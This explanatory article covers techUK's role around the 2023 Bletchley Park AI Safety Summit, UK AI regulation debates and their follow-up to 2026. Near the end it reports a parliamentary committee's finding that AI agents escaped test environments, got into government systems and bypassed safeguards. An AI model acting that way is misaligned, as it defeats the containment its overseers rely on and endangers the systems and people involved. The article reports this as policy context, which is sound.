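# techUK, the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and the UK AI Safety Institute

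## What is techUK, and what was the Bletchley Park summit for?

techUK is the largest trade association for the technology industry in the United Kingdom: companies join it, and it represents them to government and helps them find customers. In the autumn of 2023 the British government invited politicians, AI companies, academics and campaigners to the AI Safety Summit, a meeting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November about the risks of the most capable AI models. techUK hosted one of the official events that led up to the Bletchley summit. It wanted ministers to hear from more companies than the few that build such models, and to deal with near-term issues (problems that AI already causes or raises for people and companies) at the same time. At the summit the government launched a testing and research body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which has gone by the name AI Security Institute since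 February 2025.

### Whom techUK speaks for

Two weeks before the summit, Katherine Holden, then techUK's head of data analytics, AI and digital ID, gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She said techUK had around 1,000 members, from companies in the FTSE 100 share index to start-ups, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). About two-thirds were small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which usually have fewer than 250 employees.

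The association has grown slightly since. In a brochure for prospective members, techUK (2026) gives a total of over 1,100, including over 700 SMEs. That is about 64 per cent, close to Holden's figure, although the chief executive's biography on techUK's website gives only "more than 600" SMEs. The chief executive, former IBM vice president Julian David, was still in post in November 2026, when the British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026) included his chapter on "inventing well and absorbing badly". The president is Sheila Flavell, chief operating officer of the IT staffing company FDM Group.

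Members lead the councils that steer techUK's 24 programmes, one of which covers AI and data analytics, and sit on working groups that report to those councils. Staff then take the resulting positions to government. For 2025, techUK counted 47 engagements with ministers, 283 meetings with civil servants and responses to more than 100 government consultations. In its brochure, techUK offers to help companies "affect policy beneficial to their business". It therefore gives evidence on AI policy as an advocate. That evidence may still be right, and it often draws on practical knowledge that officials lack, but it is likely to favour rules that technology companies find acceptable.

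Some of the largest AI developers belong to techUK, but they are less well represented in its governing bodies. In January 2026, techUK (2026) named Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the members that had helped to found a government scheme to train workers in AI skills. The directors listed in techUK's *Our board* come from firms such as BT, BAE Systems, Intel, Samsung and Salesforce, as well as small consultancies and cyber security companies. None comes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. The eight directors whom techUK (2026) appointed from 1 July 2026 don't come from those six companies either, but work for companies including Adobe, HP, Sage and Deloitte.

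techUK (2024) published the 2024 to 2026 members of the committee that steers its work on AI. They included people from Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and the chip designer NVIDIA, among some three dozen representatives of law firms, consultancies, software companies and AI start-ups. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had no seat. A company without a seat may still belong to techUK, as Google does despite having no one on the board or the committee.

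Most techUK members do not train the largest AI models. They buy, adapt or sell AI, or sell something else entirely. A few of its richest members do train these models, so techUK is neither an association of small firms nor a front for the big laboratories. The number of SMEs also shows little about influence within techUK, because a company with a government affairs department can follow every consultation and a ten-person start-up usually cannot.

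### The AI White Paper of March 2023

Britain already had a plan for regulating AI when the government announced the summit. On 29 March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy, published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (the "AI White Paper"). A white paper sets out what the British government intends to do, often before it legislates.

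Ministers decided against creating a single AI regulator. As techUK's *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI with White Paper* (2023) explained to members on the day, existing regulators would each deal with AI in their own field, and all of them would work from five principles:

- AI systems should work safely, securely and reliably
- organisations should be suitably open about their use of AI and able to explain its decisions
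- AI should treat people fairly
- someone should oversee each system and answer for its results
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

The principles had no legal force at first. The government would legislate only if it later saw a need and Parliament had time.

Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gave an example at the Lords hearing that illustrates the reasoning behind this. The same language model may write poetry and recommend medical treatment, but the risks of the two uses have little in common. A regulator that already knows medicine is better placed to write rules for the second use than a new body that has to know every field.

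Dozens of regulators could interpret the five broad principles differently, or each could assume a problem belongs to another. To prevent this, the government proposed a central function, a unit that would coordinate the regulators, assess risks across the economy and look ahead to new ones. It would start inside government, and ministers left open whether an independent body should eventually take over. They set themselves six months to respond to the public consultation and produce a regulatory roadmap, and about a year to get the first parts of the central function running. They missed the six-month deadline, and in November the government was still referring to its "anticipated response".

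techUK backed the plan from the first day. Sue Daley, its director for tech and innovation, welcomed a "context-specific, principle-based approach", and DSIT put a supportive quotation from techUK in its own press release. According to techUK, the approach reflected what the association had recommended. Daley attached a condition, which was that the government must now give priority to building the regulators' capacity, expertise and coordination.

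In October, Holden set out that condition in more detail to the Communications and Digital Committee. She said the country had more than 95 regulators and that their understanding of AI varied widely. She thought four that techUK's members worked with were advanced, namely the regulators for financial conduct, competition, data protection and communications, but she said others had not yet considered what AI meant for them. She wanted new money for regulators in the Autumn Budget, and one shared definition of a high-risk use of AI so that a company would not face several. She also wanted the central function to be "meaningfully independent of the political cycle" and to report almost directly to Parliament, which would make it much more independent than the unit within government that ministers had proposed to start with.

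Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was less comfortable with the whole design. He accepted that regulating AI close to where people use it has advantages, but he saw a problem with foundation models, large models that other companies build their products on. Many of the risks in those products come from decisions made by the original developers, which are often outside Britain, and very few British regulators had the scope or powers to regulate those developers. For example, a hospital regulator can stop a hospital from using a faulty tool but cannot make an American laboratory test the underlying model.

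Birtwistle's point was about regulators' power over the companies that make large language models. The government could reply that the AI White Paper did cover these models, since they met its definition of AI as adaptable, autonomous software, but including a technology in a definition gives no regulator power over the company that makes it. Birtwistle had no firm view on which institution should hold that power.

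### Why the government called a summit

The Bletchley summit was about the developers that Birtwistle had in mind. When the UK government published the summit's aims on 4 September 2023, it argued that the most powerful AI systems carried risks that cross national borders and that one country's regulators could not handle alone. It gave the example of a model that spreads knowledge useful for making biological weapons.

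A second reason for the summit was the speed of AI development. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government warned that companies might soon release models many times more powerful than the current ones, that even a model's developers sometimes could not predict its abilities, and that hostile users might get hold of such models by default.

The same document set the summit's scope by defining frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because the definition compares models with the best available, rather than with a fixed test score or amount of computing power, a model at the frontier in 2023 drops out of the category as better ones appear. The definition also covers very few companies at any one time, because few can afford to train such models.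 Officials added that some narrow systems, built for a single task, could be dangerous enough to include in the discussion.

Within that scope, the UK government concentrated on two kinds of risk. Misuse means someone using a model to do harm, for instance to prepare a biological attack or a cyber-attack. Loss of control means an advanced system ceasing to act in line with human values and intentions. The government also acknowledged the risks of misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, but held that these should be addressed by other international bodies and through national policies, such as Britain's AI White Paper.

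This division of labour was defensible for a two-day meeting, but it depended on the other half of the work going ahead. That half was a framework without legal force, left to regulators whom both Holden and Birtwistle considered unevenly prepared.

The government set five objectives:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
2. a process for continuing international collaboration, including support for national and international frameworks
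3. appropriate safety measures for individual organisations to take
4. areas for joint research, including how to evaluate what models can do and how to develop new standards
5. a demonstration that safe development would allow people to use AI for good around the world

Officials planned a small meeting of around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused, but about 150 representatives of governments, industry, universities and civil society attended. Everyone else could take part in online question sessions and a series of events held beforehand. Four of those events had official partners, and techUK was the only partner from industry.

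### What the summit produced

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement with no legal force. They gave a first shared account of what frontier AI is and what might go wrong with it, promised to build up the scientific evidence together, and placed a particularly strong responsibility on the companies that develop frontier AI. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), countries also backed a "State of the Science" report on the abilities and risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, would lead the writing.

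On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for abilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. Until then, developers had mostly examined their own models. The agreement added a role for governments in evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

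One of the government's two accounts makes the agreement sound firmer than the other. According to the chair's summary, countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of models before release. In the statement on the session itself, governments only recognise "their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen, within their own laws and depending on their circumstances. Companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. Neither document includes a deadline, a penalty, or a rule that a model which fails must stay off the market. The session statement is probably the better guide to what the participants had committed to.

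Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, and one proposal would have required developers, in certain circumstances, to prove a model safe before anyone could use it. The participants put these ideas off to a short virtual summit that South Korea would co-host within six months and a full summit in France a year after Bletchley.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which techUK now names as members, took part in the testing session themselves and did not need a trade association to speak for them. If techUK's presence around the summit gave anyone more access, it was the hundreds of smaller firms that no one would have invited.

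Britain's contribution to the testing plan was AISI. The government formed it from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of specialists assembled earlier in 2023. It was meant to let the state test AI models itself and research AI safety, covering risks from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those that companies would release in 2024.

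## What part did techUK play in the summit, and whom did it want heard?

techUK spent the six weeks before the summit gathering its members' views and carrying them to DSIT. It started on 20 September with a web page, techUK's *AI Safety Summit Hub* (2023), where staff offered members a guide to the event, a series of discussions, and space for their own articles and examples. The aim was to work out what a good outcome at Bletchley would look like in practice.

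Five days later the government named techUK as one of four hosts of official events before the summit. Michelle Donelan, then the DSIT secretary, said she was determined to keep the public "informed and invested", according to UKTN's *UK unveils AI events ahead of safety summit* (2023). The government promised to use the results directly in its planning. Each host had a subject. The Alan Turing Institute took Britain's strengths in AI safety, for instance, and the British Academy took AI for the public good. techUK's event was to cover opportunities, risks and "solutions that exist in the tech sector", so its members were there partly to present solutions they already had.

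techUK also asked companies for written examples. In techUK's *Call for case studies ahead of the Global AI Safety Summit!*, staff invited accounts of how firms were managing the risks of the latest AI, including frontier models, and of useful things that AI was already doing. The deadline was 20 October, and techUK would pass the best examples to DSIT officials. It did not ask for cases in which a company had tried to manage a risk and failed, so officials were likely to see good practice rather than typical practice.

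### The roundtable of 17 October

techUK and DSIT held their joint roundtable on the morning of 17 October, a few hours before Katherine Holden gave her evidence to the Lords. People could attend in person or online, and demand was high enough that techUK stopped taking names. Members could show the government their most advanced work, point out where countries needed to cooperate, and say directly what they wanted from the summit.

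DSIT (2024) lists more than 130 participants alongside Donelan in its register of ministers' meetings. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Lloyds, Goldman Sachs, the law firm Clifford Chance, the defence company BAE Systems, Spotify, and AI start-ups such as Titan ML and Genie AI. If everyone had spoken in the two hours available, each would have had less than a minute. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, recorded a techUK roundtable on the same day with 15 other organisations, all of them also on Donelan's list, so the meeting may have split into smaller groups.

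Apart from techUK itself, only about 17 of the participants also appear on the UK government's list of organisations attending the summit, so more than 100 had some contact with the secretary of state that they would not have had at Bletchley. Camrose also discussed the summit with a few of them, Adarga, Mind Foundry and Quantexa, in separate meetings. Still, the comparison is good evidence that techUK brought more companies into the process. It is weaker evidence that small companies were heard, because many of the participants were multinationals, banks and large consultancies.

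### What the government reported hearing

By the end of October the government counted six official partners for the summit. The two new ones were Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs, and the British Standards Institution. The government also counted 24 events before the summit, with ministers at most of them, and wrote in its summary that hundreds of people and organisations had taken part. Participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda but also raised deepfakes, financial crime, job losses and discrimination, which do not depend on the most advanced models.

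The summary included a warning from someone at the events that complex rules, and the cost of complying with them, could favour "tech giants" over start-ups and SMEs. A company with ten employees may need much the same legal advice and paperwork as one with ten thousand, so it pays more in proportion to its size. The summary also mentioned a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies come to shape the rules they are supposed to obey. This would benefit larger organisations, often based outside Britain.

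The government named no speakers, required no evidence for their claims and did not present any claim as a majority view. The warning could have come from the techUK event, but founders and venture capital investors had their own meetings and the same reason to give it. It applies much better to rules for AI in general than to the tests planned at Bletchley. A test that only frontier developers must take puts no direct cost on a ten-person start-up, although the start-up might be affected later if it builds its product on the tested model.

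### Who got a seat at Bletchley

Matt Clifford, a start-up investor and one of the prime minister's two representatives preparing the summit, defended the guest list on similar grounds. UKTN (2023) reported that he said in early October that the cap on numbers meant "very tough decisions about invitations". According to Verdict, he said the cap was partly due to the small venue. Company places would go to those building the most powerful models. Some people suspected that large companies would use the summit to shut out competitors. Clifford replied that dangerous capabilities called for more scrutiny, while "companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate", according to Tech Monitor.

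Start-ups had already been asking for more than that. Alvarez Pineiro (2023), in *What do startups want from the AI Safety Summit?*, cited DSIT figures showing that 88 per cent of Britain's AI businesses had fewer than 50 employees but accounted for only 28 per cent of the sector's economic contribution. Yan Zhang of PolyAI wanted a group of less well-funded companies to "have a seat at the table". James Clough of Robin AI said many people saw safety regulation as a ploy by big tech to capture the sector. He argued that including start-ups would reduce both the risk of capture and the risk that this suspicion would undermine support for rules that mattered.

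Clough's argument is stronger than Zhang's because it holds even if a start-up has nothing special to say about frontier models. Clifford could fairly reply to Zhang that a maker of customer-service software has little to add to a discussion of biological weapons, but that would not address Clough's point about whether people outside the room would trust the result.

The complaints continued as the summit opened. In The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), Victor Botev of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai objected that smaller firms and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use, often produce new ideas but go unheard on regulation. Lewis Liu of Eigen Technologies told Verdict that worries about privacy, intellectual property and liability were holding businesses back, and that he doubted the summit would do much about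 those worries.

Some start-ups did attend the summit. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations on the published list, half of them headquartered in the United States. Of the 34 technology companies, 16 were start-ups or growing young firms, though mostly the older and larger ones. Some of those who had complained also reached ministers in other ways. Genie AI, whose founder Rafie Faruq had asked in September for panels and committees that included start-ups, was at the techUK roundtable. Camrose met PolyAI on 26 October.

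A broader protest came on 30 October, two days before the summit, in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, signed by more than 100 civil society organisations and unions. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, had coordinated it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit "a missed opportunity" and a closed event that concentrated on remote risks while the companies responsible for frontier systems tried to shape the rules. They wrote that people were already being fired by algorithm or treated unfairly when they applied for loans, and that a handful of big companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* named Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

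The government replied that places were limited but that it had engaged widely. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that DSIT had held discussions with techUK, among other organisations (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He also said the supposed split between civil society groups worried about the present and companies worried about existential risk had been "massively oversold". Clifford added that one summit roundtable had opened with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to someone who appeared to be working class.

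The published guest list partly supports the signatories. It includes the Mozilla Foundation and groups known for their work on present harms, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade union. The signatories had asked for an "equal seat at the table" for the people most exposed to harm, which is much more than a consultation beforehand. There was also little time for the consultation to change much. Ministers had published the summit's aims five weeks before the first of the four official events, and were still updating their summary of the responses the day before delegates arrived.

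techUK worked inside this process. That gave it a two-hour meeting with the secretary of state and a place at Bletchley for its chief executive, Julian David. A public attack on the guest list might have put both at risk, and it would have been awkward for an association with some of the invited developers among its members. The protesters did not lose all access by protesting, however. Camrose met Connected by Data about the summit on the day the letter came out.

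Both campaigns were concerned about small businesses and about what the signatories called harms "in the here and now", a phrase Holden also used when she set out techUK's priorities on 21 November. But the unions and campaigners wanted workers and affected communities to have a say in decisions, while techUK mainly brought in companies. Its roundtable included Workday, which sells software for managing staff, but no union.

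### techUK's verdict on the summit

David attended the summit and afterwards recorded a conversation about it with Holden, which techUK posted on its *AI Safety and Security* page (2024). His place at the summit did not include the session on testing new models. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this session had a separate invitation list.

In Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, David praised the government for bringing China and the United States into the same discussion. He had wondered whether like-minded countries would do better on their own, but decided they would not. He warned that "a showpiece every six months" would achieve little, and he did not want the more powerful countries to dominate any system of testing. He said practical results had been a big theme at all the roundtables he joined.

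techUK's written verdict on 6 November was warmer. In techUK's *Key announcements from the Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), staff wrote that Sunak and Donelan would be happy with what Britain had achieved, and gave them credit for "securing a consensus" on how to approach frontier AI. They had one reservation, which was that "the proof will be in how these initial agreements and forums develop". It remained to be seen whether countries that often disagreed could make tangible progress together.

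That was a sensible condition to attach to a set of voluntary promises, but it was mild and concerned relations between governments. In the article, techUK did not complain about the shortage of places for smaller companies, although start-up founders had been doing so publicly for weeks.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

techUK returned to the question of whose concerns counted before the next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. On 14 May it brought more than 50 senior people from member companies to meet Donelan. She told them that the Seoul summit would move beyond safety to cover innovation and inclusion as well, according to techUK (2024). Antony Walker, its deputy chief executive, shared the panel with speakers from the British Academy, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, so members heard from more than their own industry.

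Members used the meeting to ask for discussion beyond the safety of advanced models. They wanted governments to take up cross-border issues such as mutual recognition of standards, under which one country accepts that a product meets its requirements because it has met another's. They also asked how a business could be confident in the AI systems it was deploying, a natural worry for companies that buy models from others. These practical requests would be hard to meet if only frontier model developers were invited. But they came from companies that want to sell and use AI, and had little to do with the workers in the open letter.

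The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 had dropped the idea of a small meeting. According to techUK, nearly 100 countries and over 1,000 participants from business and civil society took part. techUK's members had put questions to DSIT officials in an online session on 4 February. David joined a panel on national plans for AI, and techUK ran two sessions in London on the use of AI in the economy and in public services. techUK reported a discussion in Paris of regulatory burdens that fell disproportionately on smaller companies, a worry the government had also recorded before Bletchley.

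techUK took a delegation to the next summit, in New Delhi in 2026. Before it, on 30 January, techUK had helped to run a discussion there between more than 50 people from government, business, universities and philanthropy about British and Indian cooperation on AI. Representatives of the British Standards Institution, the network company Colt and Fior Group, all from the delegation, gave short talks at an evening reception during the summit. Earlier that day, as techUK reported, the main summit had been open only to invited guests, for a meeting of national leaders and roundtables of chief executives.

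## Why did techUK want near-term issues dealt with alongside frontier risks?

techUK's members were already selling and using AI under rules that the government had announced but not finished. techUK wanted ministers to finish those rules at once, without waiting until they understood the most advanced models. Katherine Holden made this case twice in the autumn of 2023: to the Lords on 17 October, and in a list of priorities that techUK published on 21 November, nearly three weeks after the summit.

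### Holden's evidence to the Lords

Near the end of the hearing, the chair asked the witnesses for any risks they had not yet covered. Holden named misinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. Participants had raised both repeatedly at techUK's roundtable that morning. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, she called the risk "very much live" and said it probably needed further measures before the coming general election.

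She was more cautious about giving regulators new powers. After consulting members, she said that many regulators already had enough powers to oversee large language models but might lack the capacity to use them. She gave the example of the data protection regulator, which had recently used existing law to issue a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot.

Holden therefore wanted a central review first, to establish which risks were new and how far existing regulation dealt with them. She thought the Frontier AI Taskforce could do much of the research, if it had more resources and worked with industry and civil society. She accepted that regulators might need more powers, but warned against a "knee-jerk response".

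A law written before anyone has checked the existing ones may repeat them, forcing companies to comply twice. Checking existing laws first also suits companies because they face no new obligations during the review.

Holden gave two further reasons for a flexible approach. European Union lawmakers were already working on an AI law when generative AI arrived and had to update it hurriedly, whereas Britain could adapt its principles. She also compared AI to climate change, repeating a point she had heard that morning that one country's efforts would achieve little if others carried on as before.

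### Three requests and the "long tail"

After the summit, Holden (2023), in *Beyond the AI Safety Summit*, asked the government to do three things before the end of the year:

1. publish a roadmap for the AI White Paper, with a timeline, an explanation of how regulators would put the principles into practice, and details of how they would decide which uses of AI were high-risk
2. explain how the central function would operate, and give it the money and expertise to start work immediately
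3. provide funding in the Autumn Statement for the more than 90 regulators that would have to carry out the plan

Her main reason was that companies needed clarity before they would invest in Britain. She added that clear rules would help the public trust AI. Many regulators had also begun their own work on AI since March, which made the central function more urgent.

For 2024 she added AI adoption. A "long tail" of British businesses could not yet benefit from AI and risked being left behind. She wanted the government to improve their access to skills, computing power and good data, publish case studies of commercial benefits, and offer advice. techUK knew of no government advice hub that met these needs.

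This is a broad view of near-term issues, since it includes missing out on AI as well as being harmed by it. It also suits techUK commercially, because many of its members sell the products that the long tail would buy, though a small manufacturer may still need the help.

Holden wrote that conversations about "potential long-term, existential risks", the subject of the summit, had to continue, and argued that sound governance now would help to shape the technology later. In October she had called horizon scanning, or looking ahead for new risks, "fundamental". techUK wanted the government to deal with current issues and prepare for future risks, and complained that it was making progress on only one of these.

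### The missing issue of bias

Holden did not raise bias or discrimination in either text. The closest she came was listing AI ethics and an understanding of civil society issues among the skills the central function would need. By contrast, unfair treatment by algorithms was central to the open letter from unions and campaigners.

techUK could answer that its requests would help with bias indirectly, because fairness was one of the AI White Paper's five principles and a regulator with more staff could enforce it better. That works only where there is a regulator. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the same hearing that Britain had no regulator for recruitment or employment to apply the principles there, and that parts of central government, such as benefits and tax administration, had none either. Someone turned down for a job by a biased program would gain little from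 a better-funded communications regulator.

### Birtwistle's case for legal duties

Birtwistle agreed with Holden about money and the importance of the central function, but disagreed with her claim that regulators had enough powers. He said perhaps five or six did, mainly those that deal with digital services, while "a very long tail of dozens" lacked the same ability to demand information.

Even a strong regulator has limited reach over developers. Birtwistle gave the example of the medicines regulator, which can examine a medical device down to the model inside it. It can tell the developer that the model must not discriminate when used in medical devices, but it cannot impose that change on the model's other uses. This limit comes from the regulator's legal remit, so more money would not remove it.

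Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute described the same difficulty from the buyer's side. A financial regulator can hold a bank responsible for its customer service chatbot, but the bank may be unable to find out how the developer built the underlying model. Ostmann also said that someone using a chatbot at home is not a regulated organisation, so malicious use might require other kinds of law. This complicates techUK's position, because such individuals often make deepfakes, the current risk that Holden had singled out.

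Birtwistle expected the summit to produce voluntary commitments on transparency, information sharing and testing. He wanted these to "form the basis of a legal accountability framework in due course". He argued that work should start soon because a technology becomes much harder to regulate once businesses depend on it. Even a bill published the next day would take months or years to have any effect, so companies would have to make detailed promises in the meantime.

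Holden and Birtwistle were weighing the risk that Parliament might act early and regulate the wrong thing against the risk that it might act late, when changing course had become difficult. Holden's caution was reasonable in 2023 for detailed rules on how companies may build or use language models. It was less convincing for powers to obtain information, because a review of new risks depends on knowing how developers built and tested their models, and developers held most of that knowledge.

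### Parliament asks for a better balance

Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, supported techUK's timetable. In *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), issued as the summit closed, he praised the event but noted that existential risk was only one of 12 challenges his committee had identified. He wanted ministers to treat the near-term challenges with the same urgency, and to respond to the AI White Paper consultation that had closed in June. However, his list of "here and now" challenges began with bias, followed by faked speech, the identification of people from personal data, and whether developers should have to publish their models.

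Six days later Clark asked Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit, whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He expected AI to become part of most social and economic processes, where it could make existing harms worse. He also rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks, because he expected far more powerful models within a year.

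Clifford's answer was a fair reply to anyone who thought the summit had ignored bias. But he acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that views varied widely on whether bias was a safety issue at all. His answer did little to address techUK's complaint, because calling bias a safety risk does not give regulators the staff to deal with it.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had heard from Holden and Birtwistle during its inquiry, published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. It concluded that government attention was moving too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". The committee traced this shift through 2023. In April, ministers had described their new AI taskforce as a way to build British capability and encourage the use of safe models. By September, they had renamed it to stress frontier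 risk and disbanded two groups of outside advisers with broader remits.

The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, disputed this and said the work remained balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. Peers found some support for her view, including a £400,000 competition on fairness and the BridgeAI programme, which helps industries adopt AI. But the government's central function had only 23 staff, and regulators who gave evidence in November 2023, eight months after the AI White Paper, did not appear to know what was happening with the function.

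Peers also asked ten regulators about their staff. The communications regulator had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which deals with discrimination, had no data scientists or specialists in AI governance, and it had too little money to pursue legal remedies. The commission's shortages are the best evidence that the funding techUK requested could have helped people harmed by biased systems, though Holden had not argued for it on those grounds.

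On existential risk, the committee went further than techUK. It called the wider concerns exaggerated and thought it highly likely that no such risk would materialise within a decade. On the law, it ended up between Holden and Birtwistle. It thought extensive legislation aimed only at language models would be premature, which was close to Holden's view. But it also wanted:

- standard powers for the main regulators to gather information and carry out audits
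- meaningful penalties for serious wrongdoing
- compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, because it thought that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve"

techUK's short summary for members, techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, included the compulsory tests and the call for more powers. On immediate risks, it repeated the committee's call for faster action on cyber security, terrorism, child abuse material and disinformation, but left out the next sentence, on discrimination, bias and data protection. It also mentioned the recommendation on market competition without the warning about regulatory capture that went with it. A brief summary has to omit something, but these omissions match the emphasis of Holden's own list.

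### What the government delivered in February 2024

The government published its response to the consultation later that month, after techUK's end-of-year deadline. The response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), has the same title as the AI White Paper. It partly met each of Holden's three requests.

techUK got its roadmap. It consisted of a list of steps for 2024, and the government asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. DSIT issued its first guidance on applying the principles the same day. The list of steps did not include a shared definition of high-risk AI, which Holden had described to the Lords as essential.

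DSIT was also setting up the central function. It had recruited a team to assess risks across the economy, and promised a register of those risks and a steering committee with regulators. It would also review gaps in regulators' powers, much as Holden had proposed. But the function stayed inside the department, while techUK's members wanted it to be independent. Holden had told the Lords that independence would protect the work from a change of minister or an election, but would require more resources and parliamentary time.

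The weakest part was the funding, £10 million for regulators to develop their skills and tools. Divided equally, that was about £110,000 for each of 90 regulators, or about £700,000 each if only the 14 that had to publish plans shared it. Birtwistle had told the Lords that regulators in fields such as aviation and medicines received tens of millions of pounds a year, and Holden had agreed that was roughly right. The government had allocated £100 million to AISI over two financial years, ten times what the regulators would get. The difference supports techUK's claim that frontier risks were getting more attention than the regulators who were supposed to handle everything else.

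techUK did not object to the amount. In techUK's *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI*, staff asked how the government would divide the funding, and the chief executive, Julian David, said it was time to "move forward at speed". Nor did they repeat the demand for an independent central function. They did include bias and discrimination among the short-term risks that the government had promised to address.

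On deepfakes, ministers offered a call for evidence and an international dialogue about election interference. This fell short of the further measures Holden had thought necessary, and the general election took place only five months later.

The government also moved closer to Birtwistle's position. It accepted that every country would eventually need "some mandatory measures" and set out a case for binding duties on the few companies developing the most capable models. It said it would legislate only when confident that it understood the risks, and promised an update by the end of 2024. The decision passed to a Labour government after the July election.

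### No AI law by December 2026

Almost three years later, Britain still had no dedicated AI law, and ministers had not settled the argument of 2023. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

On 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models. Others concerned independent checks on developers' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, and a power to stop dangerous activity. Birtwistle had described much the same gap in 2023.

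In October, ministers added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that acting alone could restrict Britain's access to technology developed abroad (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). He also said an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). The two positions are compatible, since a minister may want the option of testing a model without requiring every developer to have its models tested.

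According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government preferred to seek common standards first, through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. This resembles the comparison with climate change that Holden had passed on to the Lords. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had already warned in 2024 that international coordination would probably be slow and must not delay action at home.

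Reynolds's worry matters to techUK's smaller members because a start-up that builds its product on an American model would suffer if the developer withheld the next version from Britain. That risk depends on the law. Leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models, so a legal duty to do so seems unlikely to drive them away, though a power to block releases might.

### More help for adoption

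techUK had more success with adoption. In June 2026 the government announced a package that covered most of what Holden had asked for in 2023, as described in techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026). It included a £100 million fund for BridgeAI, £200 million for a programme of technology training and £750 million for a supercomputer that should start work in 2030. Independent "AI champions" published adoption plans for six sectors, although the government said these were not formally part of its strategy.

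techUK took on some of the work itself. It agreed to help build a library of examples of AI in use, similar to the case studies Holden had wanted, and formed a coalition with seven other industry bodies to share good practice. It also joined an alliance of employers, unions and young people, with £20 million of government money, to study what AI is doing to entry-level jobs. The head of the trade union Prospect co-chairs the alliance, so techUK was now working with a union on a question that Holden's 2023 priorities had left out.

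AI adoption is still low, with only 25 per cent of firms using at least one AI technology, compared with 39 per cent in the digital and technology sector. The champions found that companies lacked skills and access to data, as Holden had said, and that many were unsure how to govern AI or check that it worked properly.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee linked this slow adoption to frontier safety. It wrote that AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it, and that recent incidents had damaged their trust. In these incidents, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. If the committee is right, the small businesses that techUK wants to help have a direct interest in how well frontier developers control their models, and probably in the legal powers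 that techUK was reluctant to ask for in 2023.

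## How has techUK worked with the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute?

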